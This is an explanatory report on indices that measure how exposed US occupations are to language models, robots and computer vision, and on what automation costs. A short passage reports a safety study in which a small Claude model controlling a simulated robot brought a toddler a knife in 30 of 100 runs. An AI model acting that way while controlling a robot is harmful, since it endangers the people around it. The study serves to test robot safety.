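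About 18% of US workers are in industries with high robot exposure, compared with 43% in industries with high AI exposure. "High" means more than half a standard deviation above the average industry. The standardisation gives every industry equal weight regardless of size, so the percentages depend on how many people work in the high-scoring industries. Schools and hospitals, for example, employ many people and have low robot scores. The figures therefore don't show that AI can do more than twice as much of the nation's work as robots can.

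### What the shared weights do

Both formulas divide by the total ability weight, so each occupation's weights across the 52 abilities in effect add up to 100%. A larger share for physical abilities therefore leaves a smaller share for the rest. If language models relate mostly to cognitive abilities and robots mostly to physical ones, a job can hardly score high on both measures.

A simplified, invented case with only two groups of abilities shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that language models have a relatedness of 0.9 to cognitive abilities and 0.1 to physical ones, while robots have 0.2 and 0.8. If a share c of an occupation's weight is cognitive, the rest, 1 - c, is physical. The two scores are then:

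language exposure = 0.9c + 0.1(1 - c) = 0.1 + 0.8c

robot exposure = 0.2c + 0.8(1 - c) = 0.8 - 0.6c

Increasing c raises the first score and lowers the second in a fixed proportion, so their correlation is exactly -1 for any set of occupations that differ in c.

The table applies these formulas to three occupations with invented weights. The totals are what each technology would score without the division.

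| | Cognitive weight | Physical weight | c | Language total | Robot total | Language exposure | Robot exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 8 | 6 | 0.57 | 7.8 | 6.4 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Slaughterer | 2 | 6 | 0.25 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Lawyer | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 8.2 | 2.6 | 0.82 | 0.26 |

The surgeon and the slaughterer need the same amount of physical ability. On total scores, the surgeon is more exposed than the slaughterer to both language models and robots. On average scores, the surgeon is still more exposed to language models but less exposed to robots, only because the job also requires a lot of thinking. The correlation between language model and robot exposure is about -0.27 for the totals and -1 for the averages.

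Dividing to get an average is right if exposure means the proportion of a job that a technology relates to. A surgeon's manual work is a smaller proportion of the job than a slaughterer's. But the average falls whenever a job demands more judgement, so it doesn't measure how much work in an operating theatre robots might take over.

The size of the gap between the two relatedness scores makes no difference to the correlation. If robots became far more capable, with a relatedness of 0.90 to physical abilities and 0.85 to cognitive ones, robot exposure would be 0.90 - 0.05c. All occupations would have nearly the same score, but the correlation with language exposure would still be -1, and standardising the scores would stretch the small differences back to the usual spread. If robots instead related slightly more to cognitive abilities, the correlation would be +1. In the two-group case, then,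 the formula makes the correlation perfect, and the technology determines only whether it is positive or negative.

### Why 52 abilities leave room for exceptions

Two jobs with the same cognitive share can still score differently, because the 52 abilities differ, even within a group, in how closely they relate to each technology. O\*NET classes spatial orientation as cognitive, yet no ability relates more closely to robots. Airline pilots and air traffic controllers rely on it, so their robot scores are higher than the physical content of their work alone would give them. Dancers and fitness trainers get lower robot scores than the physical content of their work would suggest, because stamina and trunk strength relate only weakly to robots. Air traffic controllers also score 0.65 for language, well above average.

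The constraint is looser but remains, because the weights add up to 1 and a higher weight on one ability leaves less for the other 51 combined. Weights on related abilities also tend to rise and fall together, since an occupation that needs manual dexterity usually needs a steady arm as well. Much of the variation between occupations is therefore still along a single dimension, from physical to cognitive work.

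The best evidence of this comes from Sartor and colleagues themselves, who built a crude version of ROE without any information about robot capabilities. It scores all 19 physical and psychomotor abilities as 1 and the other 33 as 0, and its rank correlation with the real index is 0.93. They conclude that the ability profiles in O\*NET largely determine the ranking.

The choice of judge model has little effect on the occupation scores because most disagreements between models cancel out in an average over 52 abilities. Ratings of individual pairs by the original judge, GPT-OSS-20B, and a replacement, Qwen3-14B, correlated at 0.81, but the resulting occupation scores correlated at 0.98 and the family averages at 0.99. The stability of the ranking is therefore weak evidence that the individual judgements are right.

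Removing any one of the 16 robot capabilities hardly changes the ranking of jobs, because similar capabilities remain in the index. But taking out all four manipulation capabilities moves the average occupation by 11.6 percentile points, so an index of robots that could walk and see but not handle anything would rank jobs noticeably differently.

The relatedness scores in the paper's appendix also show that robots, as Sartor and colleagues define them, are not simply physical. Averaged by type of ability, the totals are:

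| Type of ability | Number of abilities | Average robot relatedness (out of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Psychomotor | 10 | 5.8 |
| Cognitive, other than speech and writing | 17 | 5.0 |
| Physical | 9 | 3.9 |
| Sensory | 12 | 3.0 |
| Understanding and producing speech and writing | 4 | 1.2 |

On average, most cognitive abilities score as more closely related to robots than strength and stamina do. Robots need to order information, notice problems and reason about tasks, and the list of capabilities reflects this. The four abilities that involve speech and writing, which language models are built around, score lowest. This helps explain why telemarketers and literature teachers are at the bottom of ROE, and why the legal and education families score lower than the mathematicians and statisticians in the computing family.

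Averaging scores by job family makes the language and robot rankings even more opposed. Air traffic controllers break the pattern, but truck drivers and many others outweigh them in the transportation family, so a comparison of the 22 family averages doesn't show this exception. Averaging also strengthens the agreement between ROE and Anthropic's task-based robot index. Sartor and colleagues find a rank correlation of 0.78 across occupations and 0.87 across families.

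### How much of AIOE is about AI

*Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) argues that AIOE mostly measures how cognitive a job is. If so, it contains little information about AI in particular, and the shared weights matter more. The paper uses principal component analysis to find the single pattern that accounts for the most variation in the scores for the applications behind AIOE. Across 773 occupations, that pattern accounts for about 88% of the variation, so an occupation that scores high for translation usually scores high for strategy games too.

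Rai then compared AIOE with two simple indices of the cognitive and manual abilities a job requires, neither of which refers to AI. AIOE correlates at 0.85 with the cognitive index and at -0.91 with the manual one. A crude index of physical abilities also reproduces most of ROE, so both AIOE and ROE are close to measures of how manual a job is, with the sign reversed for AIOE. Two such measures would have a strong negative correlation even if they came from studies of different technologies.

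If AI relates mainly to cognitive abilities, an accurate index has to rank cognitive jobs higher, so a correlation with cognitive content doesn't prove that AIOE is wrong. But AIOE can't separate the effects of AI from anything else that sets cognitive jobs apart. For example, jobs with higher AIOE scores pay more on average, but Rai finds that they pay less when compared with jobs of similar cognitive content. The higher average pay therefore reflects the higher pay of cognitive work, and isn't evidence that exposure itself goes with high pay.

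Some of the ten applications put different jobs at the top. In an image-generation version of AIOE from Seamans's *Occupational Exposure to AI* (2024), interior designers and architects replace telemarketers and literature teachers. The common pattern is also weaker across indices from different research teams. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) compares 11 exposure scores, some based on tasks or patents, for 207 occupations. The main pattern, which the paper calls general "cognitive AI relevance", accounts for 62% of the variation.

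### Whether the inversion survives other methods

The opposition also appears between indices built without shared ability weights, which suggests that those weights aren't its only cause. *Augmented Human Capital* (2026) uses a language model to score how far AI could augment each task, then averages the scores, weighting each by the task's importance. The resulting index correlates at -0.89 with a robot score based on the text of patents. Neither measure uses the 52 abilities, although both rely on O\*NET's descriptions of tasks.

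ROE also correlates negatively with Eloundou and colleagues' task scores, both those assigned by human raters and those assigned by GPT-4. AIOE, by contrast, has a rank correlation of 0.91 across the 22 families with the estimated share of each family's work that language models complete acceptably. Across individual occupations, Yu found a correlation of 0.83 between AIOE and a separate measure of language-model exposure.

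These comparisons are not fully independent tests, since task-based language scores give physical work a zero by definition. But that rule doesn't raise the robot scores of physical jobs. A task that requires hands could score zero for both technologies, and many occupations would score zero for both if robots were bad at most physical work. The broad opposition between construction and office work is therefore very likely real. The figure of -0.93 overstates it, because the formula makes it hard for any job to score high on both or low on both.

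### What the robot scores can support

Sartor and colleagues advise using ROE to rank occupations rather than to measure their level of exposure. They asked seven people to rate 50 of the 832 pairs of capability and ability. The people ranked the pairs in much the same order as the model did (rank correlation 0.81) but gave higher ratings to 82% of them. Seven raters are too few to settle the right level. The ranking is more reliable because a general shift in the ratings would hardly affect the order of occupations.

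The construction family's score of 1.12 means only that its occupations are more closely related to robots than most others are. The index is an upper bound on what physical automation could affect, because it assumes that the capabilities will arrive and will generalise to new objects and places. The formula also treats capabilities as separable, so it can't represent a task that requires several at once. A roofer has to balance, carry and fasten at the same time, and a robot that could do only two of these would not replace a roofer.

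These limits affect research that treats the scores as a measure of AI's effects. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) compares workers in the top and bottom quarters of AIOE before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Given Rai's correlations, it is also largely comparing cognitive workers with manual workers. Anything else that affected the two groups differently after 2022, such as a change in demand for office staff or builders, could look like an effect of AI. Rai recommends that such studies control for cognitive content. A study that used ROE in the same way could mistake other changes affecting manual workers for effects of robots.

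## What robots can do in today's jobs, and at what cost

ROE ranks jobs by how closely they relate to robots that engineers still hope to build, so it doesn't show whether an existing robot could do a job or whether buying one would save money. In Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), Legate-Yang and Massenkoff estimate that today's robots can do about three quarters of the physical work in US jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of all work.

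### How Anthropic rated the tasks

The index is task-based, like most language scores. It covers about 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks, and its totals reflect how long each task takes and how many people each occupation employs, according to a South Korean news report on the study, *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026).

Legate-Yang and Massenkoff define robots as autonomous physical machines that sense and act. The definition covers driverless cars and warehouse vehicles as well as mechanical arms and humanoids. It probably excludes machines that a person steers throughout, such as Intuitive's surgical robots, which surgeons control by hand. Those robots brought in about $10 billion in 2025, according to the investor Palihapitiya (2026) in *Physical AI*.

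Anthropic's own model, Claude, did much of the rating. It analysed jobs and estimated how long tasks take, how well robots can do them and what that would cost (中村, 2026, *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*). Some of the capability ratings are inferred from examples of similar work. The standard is what robots have already demonstrated. This is stricter than ROE, which assumes future capabilities, but still fairly lenient, because a robot that has done a task in a demonstration may not be able to do it all day.

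In the language scores, the choice of rater affected the level of exposure far more than the ranking of jobs. The same may well be true of robot ratings. If so, the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

The first percentage is the share of working time spent on physical work, which Anthropic puts at 46%. Microsoft's classifier gave a similar figure, labelling about 42% of tasks as physical, and *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* classified 43.9% of 17,893 tasks as ones software could not do without a body. Those two figures count tasks rather than hours, so they are only a rough check on Anthropic's. All three also come from language models that read O\*NET's task descriptions, and the models could share a mistake.

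### The four environment tiers

A robot that can do a task in one place often can't do it in another. Anthropic therefore sorts physical tasks into four environment tiers, which are unrelated to the labels E0 to E3 in the language rubric:

1. No robot can do the task, even in a highly controlled space.
2. A robot can do it only in a space built for robots, such as an automated assembly line.
3. A robot can do it in an orderly human workplace, such as a warehouse where people also work.
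4. A robot can do it in an unstructured setting, such as a street, where conditions keep changing.

Moving a box could fall into any of the last three tiers. A fixed arm in a fenced area can lift it from one conveyor belt to another. A wheeled robot can carry it down a warehouse aisle if the floor is flat and the shelves stay where they are. Carrying it up the stairs of an unfamiliar house, past a bicycle and a dog, requires a robot that can work in an unstructured setting.

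Robots can do 74% of physical work in at least one of these settings, which is 34% of all work (0.74 × 46%). About two-thirds of that 34% is possible only in spaces built for robots, according to Palihapitiya, and about 1% of all work falls in the unstructured tier. The orderly workplaces account for the rest:

| Environment tier | Share of all working time | Share of physical working time |
|---|---|---|
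| No robot can do the task | 12% | 26% |
| Only in a space built for robots | about 23% | about 49% |
| In an orderly human workplace | about 10% | about 22% |
| In an unstructured setting | about 1% | about 2% |

Robots can do 34% of all work, but about 11% if they have to work in places designed for people. The 34% is relevant to employers who can rebuild the workplace around the machine, such as a car maker planning a new factory. Plumbers can't do this because they work in customers' bathrooms.

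Investors are funding both the rebuilding of workplaces for robots and robots that fit into existing workplaces. Tesla told its investors in October 2026 that it had begun early production on a line designed to make a million humanoids a year. Humanoids are meant to use the same stairs, doors and tools as people. Three months earlier, Travis Kalanick's industrial AI company, Atoms, received a $1.7 billion investment. Kalanick thinks humanoids suit small-scale tasks in human environments, but that industry needs machines built for one job. The table supports his view for now, since the largest group of tasks that robots can do is in spaces built for robots.

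### Drivers and packers, nurses and repairers

Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed to today's robots, while nursing and general repair are not. Anthropic finds that robots can do little of a nurse's or repairer's work even in highly controlled environments. 최 attributes this to these jobs' direct contact with patients and delicate handwork.

Rebuilding the workplace probably helps less in these jobs because much of the variation comes from the patient or the broken machine. A hospital can't standardise how a frail patient reacts to being turned in bed the way a warehouse can standardise its boxes and shelves. A repairer may not know which part has failed until they open the machine.

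An ability-based index can miss this difference. Repairers need manual dexterity, an ability strongly related to robots, which raises their ROE whether or not any robot can free a rusted bolt. ROE also does not account for where the work happens. Sartor and colleagues report that fallers, who cut down trees, and tree trimmers are among its 20 most exposed occupations, although both work outdoors on uneven ground. Heavy-truck drivers also rank near the top of ROE, so the two approaches agree on driving.

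Anthropic's index and ROE also both show higher exposure among workers with less education and lower pay, and Anthropic finds it higher among men too. Robots mostly do work that language models can't, and about 80% of working time is exposed to one or the other.

### What a robot costs for a year of work

The researchers estimated the yearly cost of using robots to do the same amount of work as a person. According to 中村, the estimate includes the purchase price, installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision. By this measure, robots are cheaper than people for 0.3% of all work, or less than 1% of the work robots are able to do. Similarly, only a minority of the tasks exposed to computer vision would be worth automating at current costs.

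Packing is one of the occupations where robots can compete on cost, and they can do 97% of the work. Robots with cameras can weld, but a welder also moves heavy parts into position, climbs ladders and inspects the finished joint. 최 reports that automating these tasks as well would cost about five times as much as the worker.

This comparison makes welding robots look less worthwhile than they could be because it counts the cost of automating the whole job. An employer could instead regroup the work so that robots do only the welding. Suppose that five workers cost $60,000 a year each and spend 40% of their time welding. Their welding adds up to two full-time jobs and costs $120,000 a year. If a robot that can weld full time costs $50,000 a year, giving each worker a robot would cost $250,000 and lose money. But two robots in a single welding bay would cost $100,000 and save $20,000, with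 people still doing the lifting, climbing and inspecting.

The study's calculation holds job content fixed, so it probably misses savings of this kind. It may also miss some costs of the new work that robots create. Amazon expects its next-generation robotic warehouse to need 30% more people in some roles, according to Palihapitiya.

Even the current cost of robots is in dispute. The title of Chaddha and Minevich's (2026) Fortune commentary, *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, gives two figures more than 17 times apart. A robot at $2 an hour would undercut almost any US worker, while one at $35 would undercut only fairly well-paid ones. The 0.3% estimate could therefore change a lot with different assumptions about robots' speed, lifespan and supervision.

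### Forty years at past prices

Robot prices have fallen by about 3% a year. Anthropic projects that if they keep falling at that rate, robots will become cheaper than people for 10% of work in 40 years.

Robot costs would have to fall by about 70% for this to happen. At 3% a year, they would fall to 0.97^40 = 0.30 of today's level after 40 years, which is the 70% drop required. A drop of that size makes robots cheaper wherever they now cost up to 1 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.3 times as much as a worker. The study also has an estimate for a 20% drop:

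| Fall in robot costs | Robots become cheaper where they now cost up to | Share of all work | Years at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | the same as a worker | 0.3% | 0 |
| 20% | 1.25 times a worker | 0.8% | 7 |
| 70% | 3.3 times a worker | 10% | 40 |

The share rises slowly at first because few jobs are close to the point where a robot pays off. Only 0.5% of work lies between the first two rows, compared with 9.2% between the second and third. A few years of slow growth would therefore be poor evidence that robots will never spread. In the welding job, the robot costs five times as much as a worker, so its cost would have to fall by 80%, which would take about 53 years.

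The calculation also holds wages fixed. If wages rose by 1% a year while robot costs fell by 3%, robots would become cheaper than workers for 10% of work in about 30 years instead of 40. If wages in exposed jobs fell instead, for example because displaced drivers looked for warehouse work, it would take longer.

A robot's speed matters as much as its price, because the study measures cost per unit of work. If robots worked twice as fast at the same price, their cost per unit would halve. Prices would then have to fall by only another 40%, which would take about 17 years at 3% a year. Fewer breakdowns and less supervision would also lower the cost per unit.

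### Whether general-purpose models would shorten the wait

The main objection to the 40-year figure is that past prices come from a different kind of robot. Engineers traditionally program a robot for one task at one site, build fixtures to hold the parts, connect the robot to other equipment and test the result. Much of this work, called integration, has to be repeated when the product changes. Sartor and colleagues name integration time and deployment cost as major barriers relative to the cost of hardware, along with the skill needed to program and maintain a robot.

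General-purpose robot models could reduce these costs. Such a model learns from data on many tasks and machines, and can then control different robots using camera images and written instructions. If a worker could show the robot a new part and tell it where the part goes, the employer would need far fewer hours of an engineer's time, a saving that cheaper hardware alone would not bring.

If a robot installation costs $200,000 a year, of which $70,000 is hardware and $130,000 is integration, supervision and other costs, and the workers it would replace cost $60,000 a year, then the total cost of the installation has to fall by 70% to match the cost of the workers, as in the study's projection.

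| Yearly fall in hardware cost | Yearly fall in other costs | Years until the robot is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 40 |
| 3% | 0% | never |
| 3% | 12% | 16 |
| 12% | 12% | 10 |

The first row matches the 40-year projection, so the projection effectively assumes that integration gets cheaper as fast as the robots. If only hardware prices fell, the robots would never become cheaper than the workers, because the other $130,000 alone exceeds the workers' cost. But if general-purpose models reduced the other costs by 12% a year, the wait would fall to 16 years even if hardware followed its old trend. Even if integration and supervision became free immediately, the remaining $70,000 for hardware would take just over five years to fall below $60,000.

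The study partly answers this objection with a faster scenario, in which robotics advances rapidly and costs fall up to four times as fast as in the past. Robots then become cheaper than human workers for 10% of work around 2040. A 70% drop in costs over 14 years averages about 8% a year. At that pace, the first 20% drop would take less than three years, so we should be able to tell the fast and slow scenarios apart by about 2030, unless most of the acceleration comes later.

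AI has made one part of integration much faster. In August 2025, Anthropic asked employees who were not robotics experts to carry out tasks with an off-the-shelf robot dog. Its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, could not do the tasks alone and had trouble even connecting to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 worked without human help and was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team on every task the participants had completed. The paper adds that language models are still far from solving robotics.

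Firms now pay specialists for jobs such as connecting to a robot and writing its software. Safety fences, grippers and fixtures also cost money. A better model doesn't directly make them cheaper, but a more capable robot may need fewer of them. Supervision costs depend on reliability, which has improved less clearly. The faster scenario therefore seems more plausible than a simple continuation of past prices, but it requires cheaper hardware and robots that can work unsupervised.

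Predictions of household and general-purpose robots have often been too early. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst said the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister expected every household in the country to have a robot by 2020. Bhamidipaty and colleagues still think that robots are now coming, because current models can handle unfamiliar settings, carry skills from one robot to another and complete long tasks.

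Robots also spread more slowly than software, even when they pay off. A company can copy a program to millions of users, but each robot has to be built, installed and maintained, as 中村 points out. Tesla plans for its new line to make a million humanoids a year at full rate. At that rate, the line would take under three days to match the world's 2025 sales of full-size humanoids, which were fewer than about 8,200.

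### Fifty years of robots and jobs

Anthropic also found that over the past 50 years, wages and employment declined more in jobs exposed to robots than in other jobs. This is consistent with robots replacing workers, but the comparison alone can't show that they did, because exposed jobs are disproportionately low-paid manual jobs, which other changes also affected.

Technological progress in general could have caused manual jobs to fall behind even without robots. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, measured exposure to new technology over almost two centuries and found that technological progress in the 20th century consistently raised demand for occupations with higher pay and education requirements.

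Studies of actual robot installations come closer to isolating the effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated in 2017 that one more industrial robot per thousand US workers lowers the share of people with jobs by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25% to 0.5%. If about 60% of people have jobs, that is roughly three to six fewer jobs per robot. They found that this effect was distinct from the effects of Chinese and Mexican imports, offshoring and other information technology.

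Using Dutch data from 2009 to 2020, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) found in *Robots and Workers* that earnings and employment fell for workers whom robots affected directly, such as blue-collar workers with routine tasks, while other workers gained. But about half of these apparent effects came from differences between the workers, because firms that adopt robots were already hiring people with greater earning potential, especially in jobs that robots don't directly affect. A simple comparison of exposed and unexposed jobs can therefore exaggerate the effects of robots.

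The 0.3% of work for which robots are cheaper today includes only work that people still do. Where robots were clearly cheaper, as in much of the spot welding of car bodies, employers have mostly installed them already, and the tasks have largely disappeared from workers' job descriptions. Robots could therefore have had large effects over past decades even though the current figure is low.

The study also estimates the pace of technical progress: of the physical tasks still beyond robots, roughly 2% have come within their reach annually. Because the 2% applies only to the work robots still can't do, the yearly gain shrinks as they improve. Robots currently can't do 26% of physical work, which is 12% of all work, so the next year's gain would be about 0.24% of all work. At this rate, they still couldn't do about 21% of physical work after ten years, and the share they can't do would take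 34 years to halve.

The rate is too imprecise to support a long projection. Working backwards from today's 74%, a steady rate of 2% a year implies that robots could do about 29% of this work 50 years ago. A rate of 1.5% implies about 45%, and a rate of 2.5% implies only 8%. The rate also leaves out an important kind of progress. When a robot moves from a fenced area to an ordinary warehouse, it moves up a tier, but the 74% doesn't change because robots could already do the task.

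### Robots at the end of 2026

General-purpose models that take in text and images, such as Claude, can now control robots, though they weren't built for it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues note that OpenAI's Astra has beaten the leading specialised robot models at manipulation. An employer could use the same model for office work and for controlling robots, which could reduce the cost of integration.

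Homes are harder for robots than factories because no two homes are alike. The robotics company Figure tested its robot in 30 homes that were new to the robot. After Figure added video of people to the training data, the share of tasks that the robot finished completely rose from 9% to 56%, according to Palihapitiya. That is much faster progress than 2% a year would suggest, although the robot still did not fully finish 44% of the tasks.

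Even a much more reliable robot may need a lot of supervision. If a factory robot handled one part a minute and succeeded 95% of the time, it would fail about 24 times in an eight-hour shift. The cost per unit of work depends heavily on whether most of those failures stop the line or can be fixed by a person in seconds.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues had five Claude models control a simulated robot in everyday situations designed to expose problems. The models nearly always behaved safely when they read about a situation, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they had to act in them. The small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The tests don't measure how often this would happen in a real home, but they suggest that a model's good judgement in text is weak evidence that it would control a robot safely.

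Robots can also be superhuman at the main part of a task and unable to do the rest. *The 9 absolute weirdest robots on planet Earth right now* (Taylor, 2026) describes a robot that ran 100 metres two tenths of a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. Its programmers had not taught it to stop, so it ran into a padded wall at full speed and was carried off the track on a stretcher.

Driverless cars are the most advanced example of robots in an unstructured setting. Waymo's cars carry paying passengers in several US cities with nobody at the wheel and, according to the company's own analyses, have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

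Unusual situations still cause trouble for driverless cars. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, then a rival of Waymo. The car hit her, stopped, and pulled over with her underneath. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Waymo has also issued several recalls to correct its software.

Self-driving cars can have a low crash rate and still have failures like this one, because the situations that cause them make up a tiny part of all driving. A task rating for driving can't easily reflect both the low crash rate and the failures. It also can't reflect permission to operate, which Cruise lost in a day while its cars' abilities stayed the same.

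## Vision and machine control, between text and physical handling

A driverless car and a program that reads X-rays both rely on computer vision, but only the car's software must also control a moving machine. Workers also use their eyes in different ways. Radiologists and quality inspectors report what they see, graphic designers make images, and drivers and warehouse pickers use sight to guide their movements.

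| Use of vision | Examples | What has to replace the worker | Where the indices count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an image and reporting | Inspecting products, interpreting scans | Software and a camera | AIOE's image recognition, the image label in the 2023 task rubric |
| Making an image | Designing a poster or a room | Software | AIOE's image generation, the same image label |
| Seeing in order to act | Driving, picking items from a shelf | A machine that senses and moves | ROE, Anthropic's robot index |

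A claim that a job is "exposed to vision" could therefore refer to a radiologist, an architect or a truck driver.

### Image generation in the ability-based index

Three of the ten applications behind AIOE involve images, but the full index correlates so closely with its language-only version (0.979) that we can infer almost nothing from an occupation's score about its exposure to image applications in particular.

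Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *Occupational Heterogeneity in Exposure to Generative AI*, scored image generation separately, using the same formula as for language. Seamans lists the 20 highest-scoring occupations on each version, and the two lists have no occupation in common. The image list contains these (with their ranks):

| Field | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Design and media | Interior designers (1), art directors (4), commercial and industrial designers (9), film and video editors (10), graphic designers (11), multimedia artists and animators (18), desktop publishers (19) |
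| Architecture, engineering and construction | Architects (2), chemical engineers (3), mechanical drafters (6), mining and geological engineers (7), civil engineers (8), architectural and civil drafters (14), environmental engineers (16), construction managers (17) |
| Science and statistics | Astronomers (5), mathematicians (12), social scientists not listed elsewhere (13), statistical assistants (20) |
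| Transportation | Air traffic controllers (15) |

Chemical engineers rank eight places above graphic designers, even though designers make images for a living, and air traffic controllers score highly without making any. This is probably because engineers and controllers have to picture objects in space, which raises an ability-based score even if they never draw them. A high score is therefore better evidence that a job needs visual and spatial thinking than that image software could do the work.

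The language and image lists differ much less by industry than by occupation. Architectural and engineering services rank first for images, and legal services fall from first for language to ninth for images, but 11 of the top 20 industries are on both lists. One reason for the overlap is that an engineering firm employs managers and accountants as well as engineers.

Language and image scores both rise with pay and education, but the link with education seems weaker for images. The Federal Reserve's *Educational Exposure to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) linked the scores to the jobs of US college graduates. Graduates' jobs averaged 0.76 for language and 0.56 for images, where 0 is the average occupation.

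Exposure differs greatly by field of study. The scores below compare the jobs held by graduates from nine groups of college majors, and a score of 0 is the average among those groups.

| College major | Language | Image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and computer science | 1.10 | 1.49 |
| Engineering and technology | -0.15 | 1.67 |
| Economics and business | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Social sciences | 0.79 | -0.46 |
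| Education | 0.68 | -0.69 |
| Biological and health sciences | -2.02 | -1.09 |

Across all nine groups, the two columns correlate at only about 0.39. Among all occupations, both versions mostly separate desk work from manual work, but few graduates do manual work, so other differences between the two technologies show up more clearly. Engineers earn more than teachers, so among graduates, image exposure probably follows pay more closely than language exposure does. The Federal Reserve found that majors with a higher share of women were much less exposed to image generation (correlation of -0.67), but it found no significant relationship for language.

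### What happened to the image label

E3 is the image label in the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues. Raters applying it imagined that the worker had a language model and a system that could view, caption and create images. The label covered both reading images, such as scanning them or extracting text from PDFs, and creating or editing digital images to instructions. It left out most uses of sight to guide action, because the imagined system couldn't take in video or read precise measurements from a picture.

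The separate label was only meant to make rating easier. Since the final scores treat E3 as E2, an image task counts as zero in alpha, half a task in beta and a whole task in gamma. Suppose a poster designer has ten equally weighted tasks, of which two are writing (E1), six are making images (E3) and two are meeting clients in person (E0). The designer's alpha is 20%, beta is 50% and gamma is 80%. An office worker would get the same scores if the six image tasks were replaced by six that need a tool for searching company files. The three scores therefore don't show whether an occupation's exposure comes from images or from other software.

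Graphic designers and insurance appraisers of car damage are among the five occupations whose exposure scores varied most. Both jobs depend on images, so the treatment of E3 may partly explain the variation. It can't be the whole explanation, since the other three are search marketing strategists, financial managers and investment fund managers.

GPT-4 could already interpret images when the researchers wrote the paper, but they left this ability out of alpha. That choice matters more now that ordinary chatbots accept photographs and produce pictures. Many tasks that required a hypothetical image system in 2023 would count as E1 today, because the model alone can do them. Indices that still use the 2023 labels count those tasks as half exposed at most, unless they use gamma.

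### Pricing a vision system in 2023

None of these scores accounts for cost. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) made the first detailed estimate of which vision tasks would be worth automating. It mainly covers image-reading tasks, such as checking food, products and medical scans.

O\*NET's tasks were too broad to sort into vision and non-vision tasks, so the researchers first split each one into the work activities it involves. For example, one task is to operate diagnostic equipment, such as an ultrasound machine, and interpret the resulting images. The researchers counted interpreting the images as a vision task but not operating the equipment. They went through the combinations of task and activity by hand and found 420 vision tasks.

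They then asked people who knew each job how accurate a worker has to be, with an average of nine answers per task. From the required accuracy and the complexity of the task, they estimated the cost of a system that would perform as well as a person over five years:

- Engineers would cost $1,765,000 to build the system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. These figures came from a case study and were the same for every task.
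- Training data would cost more for tasks that need higher accuracy or involve more complex distinctions.
- Computing would cost $0.34 an hour, both to train the system and to run it, and the price would fall by 22% a year.

A firm would automate the task if this total was less than the wages and benefits it would pay workers for their time on the task over the same five years.

The paper's example is a bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera system that spotted spoiled food would save about $14,000 a year in wages. With benefits included and future savings discounted at the study's rate of 5% a year, the savings would total roughly $95,000 over five years. The engineering alone would cost about $2.9 million.

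The researchers also considered a bare-bones project in which data and computing are free and a small team does the engineering. Their cost assumptions imply the following break-even points for the bakery:

| Project | Cost over five years | Bakers needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, engineering only | $2.9 million | about 150 |
| Bare-bones | $0.7 million | about 38 |

The result was similar for the whole economy. Vision tasks accounted for 1.6% of workers' pay at US businesses outside farming, and automation was worthwhile for 23% of that, or about 0.4% of all pay. About 36% of jobs included at least one vision task, but these tasks never made up more than about 30% of an occupation's work, so a firm that automated all of them would usually still need the worker for the rest.

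The estimate was fairly robust. Changing one cost assumption at a time raised it from 23% to at most 33%, and assuming that a system was worth twice as much as the worker it replaced raised it to 30%. Even assuming the bare-bones project raised it only to 49%, because so many vision tasks take up a small part of the day for a few people in each firm.

### Why scale mattered

A firm pays most of the cost of a vision system before the system inspects anything, so the cost per inspection falls as the number of inspections rises. Svanberg and colleagues found that a company with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. Most of the 23% must therefore have come from even larger employers.

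Automation becomes worthwhile for more vision tasks when firms share a system. If a single system did every instance of a task across the country, automation would be worthwhile for 88% of vision tasks, weighted by pay. Sharing within an industry would achieve most of that gain. A small bakery can't afford to develop a system for spotting spoiled flour, but a supplier could develop one and rent it to thousands of bakeries.

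The researchers doubted this would happen quickly. A system that finds broken bones on X-rays may not find tumours on an ultrasound, although O\*NET puts both in one task. A supplier also has to persuade thousands of firms to buy, and those firms may not want to share the images needed to train the system.

They expected falling costs to matter more. If the cost of a system fell by 50% a year, automation would be worthwhile for half of vision work by 2026. If it fell by 10% a year, the share would still be below half in 2042. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by some of the same researchers, describes two phases. Firms first automate the tasks that are already worth automating, and then progress slows until systems become much cheaper or suppliers find new ways to sell them.

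### Automating part of a task

In the 2024 model, firms could either replace the worker completely on each task or do nothing. This made automation look expensive, because the last few errors cost the most to remove. In the study's cost formula, halving a system's error rate takes about 320 times as many training examples. About 40% of the tasks needed more than 95% accuracy, which is beyond the range of the data behind the formula, so their cost estimates are especially uncertain.

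Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, returned to the same 420 tasks and let firms choose how much of each to automate. For example, an inspector who checks 1,000 photographs a day might get a system that reliably clears 800 of them. The firm would save most of the inspector's time on the task without paying for the accuracy needed for the other 200.

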